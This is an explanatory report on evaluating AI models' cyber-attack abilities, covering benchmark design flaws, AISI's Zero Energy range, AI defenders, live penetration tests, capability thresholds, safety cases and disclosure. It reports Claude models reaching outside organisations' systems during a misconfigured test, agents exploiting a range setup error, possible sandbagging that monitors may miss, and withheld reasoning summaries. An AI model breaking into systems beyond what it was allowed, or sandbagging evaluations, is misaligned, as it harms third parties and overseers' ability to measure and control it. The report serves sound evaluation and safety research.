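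Broken tasks lower the maximum possible score. If 35% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible as set, no model can score above 65% under the strict rules.

Differences between models also don't show up on tasks that are too hard. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, so those challenges can't show how far apart the two models are.

A range can go from too hard to too easy within one generation of models, as AISI found with Zero Energy. Success rates on that range clearly separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but don't show which of the two Astra models is better. Evaluators could still compare how much time or money the two Astra models need, at least until a harder range is available.

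### Scores that look comparable but aren't

Scores on the same benchmark may cover different sets of tasks. For example, Peters notes that Anthropic's score of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Cybench came from a subset of the tasks. There may be good reasons to leave some tasks out, as with those dropped from InterCode-CTF, but the resulting score isn't comparable with one from the full set.

Token budgets and numbers of runs can differ even within one set of results. In its April report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels of CTF tasks and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. This makes the gap between a model's scores on the easier and harder levels smaller than it would be with the 2.5 million limit throughout. On the easier levels, UK AISI also averaged ten runs for older models and five for newer ones. Those averages can still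 be compared fairly, since five runs estimate the same quantity as ten, only less precisely. Counting tasks solved at least once would be unfair to the newer models, because the older ones had twice as many attempts.

Scores from different scaffolds aren't directly comparable either. Even when two models have the same scaffold, tasks, budget and number of attempts, evaluators should compare the results task by task. Suppose two models each make one attempt at 40 tasks. Both solve 20 and both fail 13, while the first alone solves six and the second alone solves one. The first model wins by 26 to 21, but their results differ on only seven tasks. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would occur about one time in eight.

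## Does success in a test carry over to defended networks?

A model that breaks into a test network every time might still fail against a real company, because most tests leave out the people and software that would try to stop it. These tests also leave out some things that help real attackers. Agents have broken into real systems, so their skills carry over to some extent, but few tests have run strong models against defenders who respond.

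### What tests leave out

An agent in a typical CTF or range can assume there is a way in, so it has good reason to keep trying. A real attacker may spend weeks on a network that has no way in.

| Most tests | Real attacks | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | There may be no way in | Easier |
| Evaluators planted the weakness | Weaknesses arise by accident and may not fit together into an attack | Usually easier |
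| Nobody defends the network | Staff and software may block the attacker | Easier |
| Noise costs nothing | A careless scan may give the attacker away | Easier |
| A flag marks the end | The attacker must work out what is valuable and where it is | Easier |
| The target is fixed | The attacker can choose the weakest of many targets | Harder |
| There are no employees | The attacker can trick people into helping | Harder |
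| The network is new and tidy | Old machines and forgotten passwords accumulate | Harder |
| The agent works alone on a limited budget | A person can steer it and pay for more attempts | Harder |

The last four rows matter a lot in practice. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had human experts attack two infrastructure organisations that had agreed to the exercise. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the team got into one of the organisations. A web application still had its default passwords, which let the team send phishing emails from a trusted internal address. Later the team found passwords stored in plain text on an administrator's computer. A purpose-built range may contain none of these openings unless somebody adds them.

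### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be more realistic than its earlier ranges. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal. The range took five months to build, with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

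*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate networks for corporate work, management and research. Each uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows machines. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and protective software monitors individual machines.

The agent started on its own attack machine with a network connection but no account in the company. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's built-in administrator. The hash would give the agent control of the Windows systems there.

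| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If that run is counted as a failure, the model's success rate is still 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much.

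AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. It reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to withstand the models for much longer.

The setup error mentioned earlier was in the range's router. AISI had meant the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards. The error let an agent fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and so reach the protected internal services directly.

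The test therefore shows that the models could take over the research network once they could reach the internal systems, but not that they could have broken in from outside. The result is still serious because real attackers often get inside by tricking an employee. They may also gain a working account that way, which these agents didn't have.

If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same router error, its failures show that the head start alone was not enough to solve the range. They are weaker evidence about how hard the internal network was, because an agent had to find the error to benefit from it, and GPT-5.6 Sol may never have done so. Companies misconfigure routers too, so finding the error was a real skill, but the error also made the network less secure than its designers intended.

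Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in other ways. The protective software worked automatically, but no security staff or AI system responded to its alerts. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, including Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal login secrets. The machines' security updates also dated from before September, so they were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

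The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use. It is hard to know whether these differences made the attack easier or harder. The network had no real users and no old, neglected systems, which probably made the attack harder.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. The definition of that threshold covers two abilities: building zero-day exploits, and devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second, but it is debatable whether it counts as a hardened target, given the router error and the disabled protections.

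SpecterOps has a commercial link to OpenAI. On 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this link affected the results.

### What happens when someone defends the network?

The clearest way to measure the effect of defenders is to run the same attack with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and AI agents as the defenders. The table shows the flags the attacker captured in an hour on two simulated networks when Opus 4.6 was also defending.

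| Defence | 6 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0–55%, but this range leaves out the single-machine results. On the larger network, protecting one machine made almost no difference. The paper says these defenders prevented 30% to 40% of captures, but that figure includes the ten flags that the attacker didn't capture even without a defender.

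The defenders achieved their perfect results on the larger network by blocking connections so aggressively that every server became unreachable. A company that did this might halt its own business, so the zeros probably overstate what a practical defence could achieve.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two professional training ranges. On one, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when a defender was present. On the other, which simulated a company network, an Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and made the attacker take three times as long. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. It responded poorly, failing to change the compromised passwords and locking itself out.

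These defenders had administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. On the professional ranges, they also had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. Real defenders should know their own network, but they don't usually get half an hour's warning. Companies that develop security agents and sell cyber ranges contributed to the paper, and they have an interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders.

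In the CISA exercise, one organisation's security team caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 2 to 20 minutes. The other organisation didn't respond at all. CISA's experts still took over the whole Windows network at both. An undefended range is therefore a fair imitation of some real organisations, and even a fast response may not stop an attacker.

Defenders who responded within minutes would still have had many chances to interrupt a 15-hour run on Zero Energy. The number of chances would depend on how noisy the agent was. AISI gave the agents no reason to be quiet, so a noisy run wouldn't show that they were unable to avoid detection.

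Some evidence suggests that agents are worse at hiding than at attacking. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 internal machines, most of which were decoys that played no part in the intended attack. Some ranges also had antivirus software, fake services designed to expose intruders, or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. GPT-5.5 did best, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks when told only where to start and 46.3% when given the network layout and details of the weaknesses.

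When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly triggered fake services and left warnings in the logs. The overall score combines ranges with different defences, so it doesn't measure how much the defences reduced success. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, but Liu and colleagues excluded 12 of its runs because the model refused to continue.

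Irregular's short challenges show a similar weakness. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. The evasion scores give no sign that stealth improved along with the other skills, though they come from only a few of the set's 22 challenges.

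The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen ran nine American and nine Chinese models against a defended Active Directory network. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software beyond an attack machine, so a better scaffold might have let others finish.

Pass rates alone don't measure how close the defenders came to stopping an attack. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes a more informative measure, the time from an attacking agent's first observable action until the defender first detects the agent. Evaluators could compare this with the time the agent needs to reach its goal. An agent that succeeds in 15 hours but sets off an alarm in the first ten minutes poses much less danger to a well-staffed company than one that goes undetected until it succeeds.

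### FrontierCyber's real systems

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite makes tests more realistic by using real phones, databases and other products with many of their normal defences. According to *FrontierCyber*, each challenge fixes the system under attack, the goal, and the agent's starting position and resources. Every model therefore faces the same problem but must find its own route to the goal.

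Success against real products is more meaningful because a flaw in a current database program may affect every organisation that uses it. GPT-6 Astra found such a flaw, which let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. But the suite also includes older software with known flaws, so not all 86 solved challenges were new discoveries.

The benchmark is hard to repeat because the products change. An update may close the only way in, or somebody may publish the flaw. Irregular therefore records the exact version of every system and compares models only when it has tested them on the same set at the same time. It would not compare a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on identical software, because information published in between could have made the challenges easier.

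Grading is uncertain too, because Irregular has to revise its predictions of difficulty after seeing what models can do.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did about equally well on the first three levels, which suggests that the predictions didn't separate easy challenges from hard ones well. The rise from 34 to 86 solved challenges doesn't depend on the predicted levels, so it is better evidence of progress than the results at any single level.

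Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it may install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the model access only to the browser. If the app's name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably obtained information that the browser should not reveal. This can expose a new flaw even when the model fails the challenge.

Another drawback of new flaws is that Irregular must report them and withhold the technical details while real systems may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't check the most impressive results.

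Irregular sells evaluations and worked with OpenAI on this one, so it benefits if developers believe that older benchmarks are inadequate. Even so, it reports that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. This is consistent with the Zero Energy result, because Irregular tested mostly individual products, while AISI tested a whole network with some protections missing. FrontierCyber doesn't yet test stealth, though Irregular says it could add challenges in which the agent must avoid triggering alerts.

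### Agents and professionals on a live network

The most realistic comparison with people comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professionals and several agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers compared the professionals' results with those from the agents' first ten hours, and scored each valid finding by severity and technical difficulty.

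| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The researchers built the ARTEMIS scaffold themselves, and its best version beat nine of the ten professionals. They also designed the scoring system, but that version would have come second if scored on severity alone. It cost $59 an hour, close to the paper's figure of $60 for a professional. The version that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour and beat half the professionals.

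The study also tested directly whether success in CTFs carries over. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the simpler CyAgent scaffold, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, the lowest score of any listed participant. An evaluator who saw only the Cybench results would have had no reason to expect this gap. The study ran each setup only once on the live network, but the difference is plausible because ARTEMIS was designed for long, complicated work.

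The agents had different weaknesses from the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals missed because their browsers would not open it. ARTEMIS also reported more false findings, such as a successful login when the site had returned it to the login page.

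The network was live but not properly defended, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. This applied to people and agents alike, so the ranking is still informative, but it doesn't show how many participants would have got past a security team that was trying to stop them. The models also date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents could do.

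### Do tests overstate the danger?

A test score probably overstates the chance of breaking into a particular, well-monitored company if the test has no defenders and is guaranteed to have a solution. But agents have compromised real organisations, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss success in artificial tests as irrelevant to real attacks.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is one example. Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag* describes others, in which three Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests run with Irregular. They reached a production database and compromised an application on the public internet. The prompt had described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online.

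Criminals are using AI in attacks too. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that attackers broke into an internet provider, accessed subscriber records and planted malicious access tools on three servers within 13 minutes. That is about as long as the better security team in the CISA exercise took to isolate a machine. Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin (2026) say in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* that AI assistance accelerated the attack. The case is weaker evidence about autonomous agents because people may have made the important decisions.

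Such incidents show that real break-ins are possible, but they don't establish a success rate. Successful attacks are more likely to become public than failed ones, and nobody knows how many attempts have failed. The agents also mostly attacked whatever they happened to reach, so their targets may have been less secure than a bank or a power company.

A low success rate could still be dangerous because attempts are cheap. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, could break into only one in 20 real networks, and each attempt cost $168, the same as its median run on Zero Energy. The average cost of a break-in would be about $3,400. Failed attempts might cost more than $168 each, and they might alert the defenders. But an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can move on to another.

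## What must a report disclose before a decision can rest on it?

Developers use test results to decide when to release a model and who may use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after the model showed critical hacking ability in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI then planned to open its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. In response to the result, it also encrypted its copies of Astra, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules.

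Governments also contribute evidence. AISI tested Astra before its release, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's cyber range results. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. However, OpenAI's leadership made the final judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

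### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer has committed to take further precautions. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds that six of the Forum's members had in January 2026.

| Developer | Cyber threshold, shortened |
|---|---|
| Amazon | The model materially helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, beyond what public tools allow |
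| Anthropic | It can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (first of three) | It can break into a well-protected company network from start to finish |
| Microsoft ("High") | It gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
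| OpenAI ("Critical") | It can build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

These thresholds call for different evidence. Amazon's is about uplift, so the most direct test would be a trial with people. Meta's calls for a realistic range, and its example of good protection is a network with every security update installed. Zero Energy's updates were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so even 12 successes in 12 runs there wouldn't settle whether a model had crossed Meta's threshold.

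The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to use their own judgement. Two developers could therefore get identical results and reach opposite decisions. The Forum recommends combining several evaluations, but says nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as "Critical" depended heavily on judgement. OpenAI gives a numerical warning level for most of its biology tests, often based on how well experts do, but gives none for its cyber benchmarks, so no score automatically determined the decision. Its own specialists watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system using previously unknown flaws, which fits the "Critical" definition well. However, Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target, and the definition requires exploits for "many" hardened systems.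 Treating the model as Critical was a reasonable precaution.

### A safety case for "the model cannot"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what one could look like for a model that is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk even without safeguards. Each step in the argument depends on the one before.

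| Link | Example from the template | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | An easier route to harm that nobody considered |
| Proxy task | One set of CTFs on finding flaws and another on exploiting them | Puzzles that are a poor guide to real infrastructure |
| Evaluation setting | An agent works on the tasks with some human oversight | A weak scaffold, a small budget or refusals |
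| Result | The score is below that of a cybersecurity apprentice | Dead servers, or a badly measured apprentice score |
| Claim | The model can't raise the non-expert to an apprentice's level | Any of the failures above |

Goemans and colleagues write down the assumption behind each step of their argument. For example, using "the model failed these CTFs" to support "the model is bad at finding flaws" assumes that the tasks and test conditions are representative. They also list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

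A single failed control can leave a report's conclusion unsupported. Suppose apprentices solve 8 of 20 tasks on average and the model solves 6, so the developer concludes that it is below the threshold. A reviewer then finds that the target server never started in four of the failed attempts. With working servers, the model could have scored anywhere from 6 to 10, so the result no longer supports the developer's conclusion, although the model may still be too weak to be dangerous.

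Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If a safety argument depended on five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, it would have only a 59% chance of holding. The probability that the model is safe could be higher, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is faulty.

The weakest part of the template seems to be testing the easiest routes to harm first, on the assumption that a model that fails at those would probably fail at harder ones. Irregular's difficulty ratings showed that what is hard for people isn't always what is hard for models, so failure on tasks that look easy is only moderate evidence that a model would fail at the rest.

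The template also can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Developers are supposed to watch for these after release and withdraw the model if necessary. They can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, so Goemans and colleagues want more foresight in a safety case for an open-weight model.

### Why "cannot" needs more evidence than "can"

OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound because a better setup might turn a failure into a success. Even if a model fails all ten attempts in one setup, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate in that setup still extends to about 31%. An evaluator would need roughly 370 failures in a row to bring the upper end down to 1%, and an attacker who can retry easily might still find a 1% chance worthwhile.

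Confounds such as shortcuts can raise a model's score and make it seem to have a skill it lacks, while others, such as a token budget that is too small, can lower the score and hide a skill it has. A report that carefully rules out shortcuts but doesn't state its token budget may therefore be good evidence that a model is dangerous but almost worthless as evidence that it is safe.

Goemans and colleagues say limited elicitation may be enough if the attacker is a beginner. For a skilled attacker, they want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools and further training until the gains become small. Even then, the test could underestimate what the model could do for a government, which might have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train it on. They therefore propose setting the threshold low enough that a moderate underestimate wouldn't matter. They also thought the models of 2024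 were very unlikely to sandbag, an assumption that needs more support now that OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch Astra doing so.

Developers of the strongest models can no longer rely on a general claim that their models lack dangerous cyber skills. OpenAI has classified Astra as Critical, so it has to argue that safeguards prevent misuse or that the model won't cause harm of its own accord. The safeguards argument depends on tests of the version people will use, so a report has to state which version produced each score.

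### What evaluators should report

The field has no standard checklist for what to disclose. CAISI focuses on how evaluators ran a test and checked for shortcuts, while Goemans and colleagues focus on whether the result supports a claim about risk. The Frontier Model Forum mostly describes current practice and says less about what to publish. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for people who build tests of agents, and Kouremetis and colleagues say it made CVE-Bench's scores less inflated.

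The table sets this guidance beside what OpenAI published about Astra's cyber tests.

| Item | Guidance | Published for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Frontier Model Forum: developers often test before adding safeguards, after adding them, and close to release | Model named, but safeguards not specified in the benchmark descriptions |
| Information condition | CAISI: document the rules for each benchmark | Full list of starting materials for ExploitBench, including the fix |
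| Tools and network access | CAISI: state what agents may use, including the internet | ExploitGym offline; web access in the expert-supervised tests |
| Budget | Goemans and colleagues: document the elicitation | ExploitGym results at different token budgets |
| Number of attempts | CAISI: share the test configuration | Five per task on ExploitBench; results for one and four on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test |
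| Transcript review | CAISI: share transcripts, or at least the review method | Automated checks described for two benchmarks |
| Environment faults | Goemans and colleagues: independent review to rule out serious errors | A faulty grader and a browser build with some protections missing |
| Human baseline | Goemans and colleagues: measure or estimate how attackers of different skill would do | None in the benchmark descriptions |

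A report should name the model version it tested, because leaving it out can cause public disagreement. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, while others thought it was far ahead. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to people discussing an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI tested in April. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

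The number of attempts matters when interpreting Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI gives full credit for a vulnerability if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. Astra therefore succeeded at least once on each of the 41 vulnerabilities, but it could have failed many individual attempts.

Two scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare if the budgets or task sets differ. Wang and colleagues originally gave agents two hours for each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. OpenAI used a later version with 869 tasks and limited tokens instead of time. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI published results at several levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, so readers can see whether performance was still rising at the highest setting.

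CAISI learned by accident that network access matters. It had been running a coding benchmark with internet access, and found out that other evaluators ran it without only when it read transcripts they had posted. Its prompt for CVE-Bench banned looking up additional details of the vulnerability, a rule so broad that it could be read as banning downloads of the target's source code, which CAISI considered fair. A model that obeyed the rule strictly could have scored lower than an equally skilled one that didn't.

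### Do developers disclose whether they checked for shortcuts?

Kouremetis and colleagues found in July 2026 that four developers had reported cyber evaluations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), but none had reported checking the results for shortcuts. Anthropic had checked transcripts and excluded tainted attempts in its software engineering tests of Claude Opus 4.7, but didn't report doing the same for its cyber tests. Google didn't publish numerical scores for its internal CTFs. The developers may have made checks they didn't mention, but readers had no way to know.

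The finding no longer fully holds for OpenAI. In its September documentation for Astra, OpenAI counts an ExploitGym success only if an AI judge confirms that the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI also found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can find flaws in JavaScript engines, couldn't reliably identify which flaw an agent had triggered. OpenAI added a second agent that reads the record of the attempt and tests whether repairing the relevant code stops the attack.

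OpenAI also admits that contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The second result is more useful than the perfect score alone because it shows that memory doesn't explain the whole improvement.

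For Anthropic and Google, the July review is evidence only about the releases it covered. Anthropic has since added ExploitGym to its tests and used it again for Mythos 5.1. ExploitGym's official scoring checks for the intended flaw, but a developer can run the tasks without that check, as OpenAI did in the runs that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Naming the benchmark therefore doesn't establish that anyone checked the passes.

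### How much has to stay secret?

Publishing transcripts is the most open option. After people discovered that agents could find answers in the version history of a popular coding benchmark, outsiders could use its public transcripts to measure the effect on the leaderboard. A summary written before the discovery wouldn't have allowed this, because whoever wrote it wouldn't have known what to look for.

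Cyber transcripts are harder to publish because they may contain working attacks on software that people haven't yet updated. OpenAI withholds the product names and technical details of Astra's browser and operating-system attacks for this reason. A transcript can also reveal the task and its solution, which would spoil a private task set for future models. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. If that isn't possible, it asks for the test configuration and the method of review.

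The need for secrecy doesn't justify omitting the number of attempts, the token limit or the share of passes that reviewers rejected, because an attacker learns almost nothing from them. The scaffold is harder to disclose safely, because a detailed account of how evaluators got the best performance out of a model could help attackers do the same. Evaluators could describe the scaffold in general terms and give the full details to a trusted reviewer. Details of an attack can become safe to publish once most users have installed the fix.

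Goemans and colleagues recommend independent review of both the elicitation report and the transcripts. A reviewer outside the team can then check the evidence without it being made public, but only with enough time and access. AISI had limited time to test how well Astra could be monitored and couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent. On long simulated cyber attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from what AISI received.
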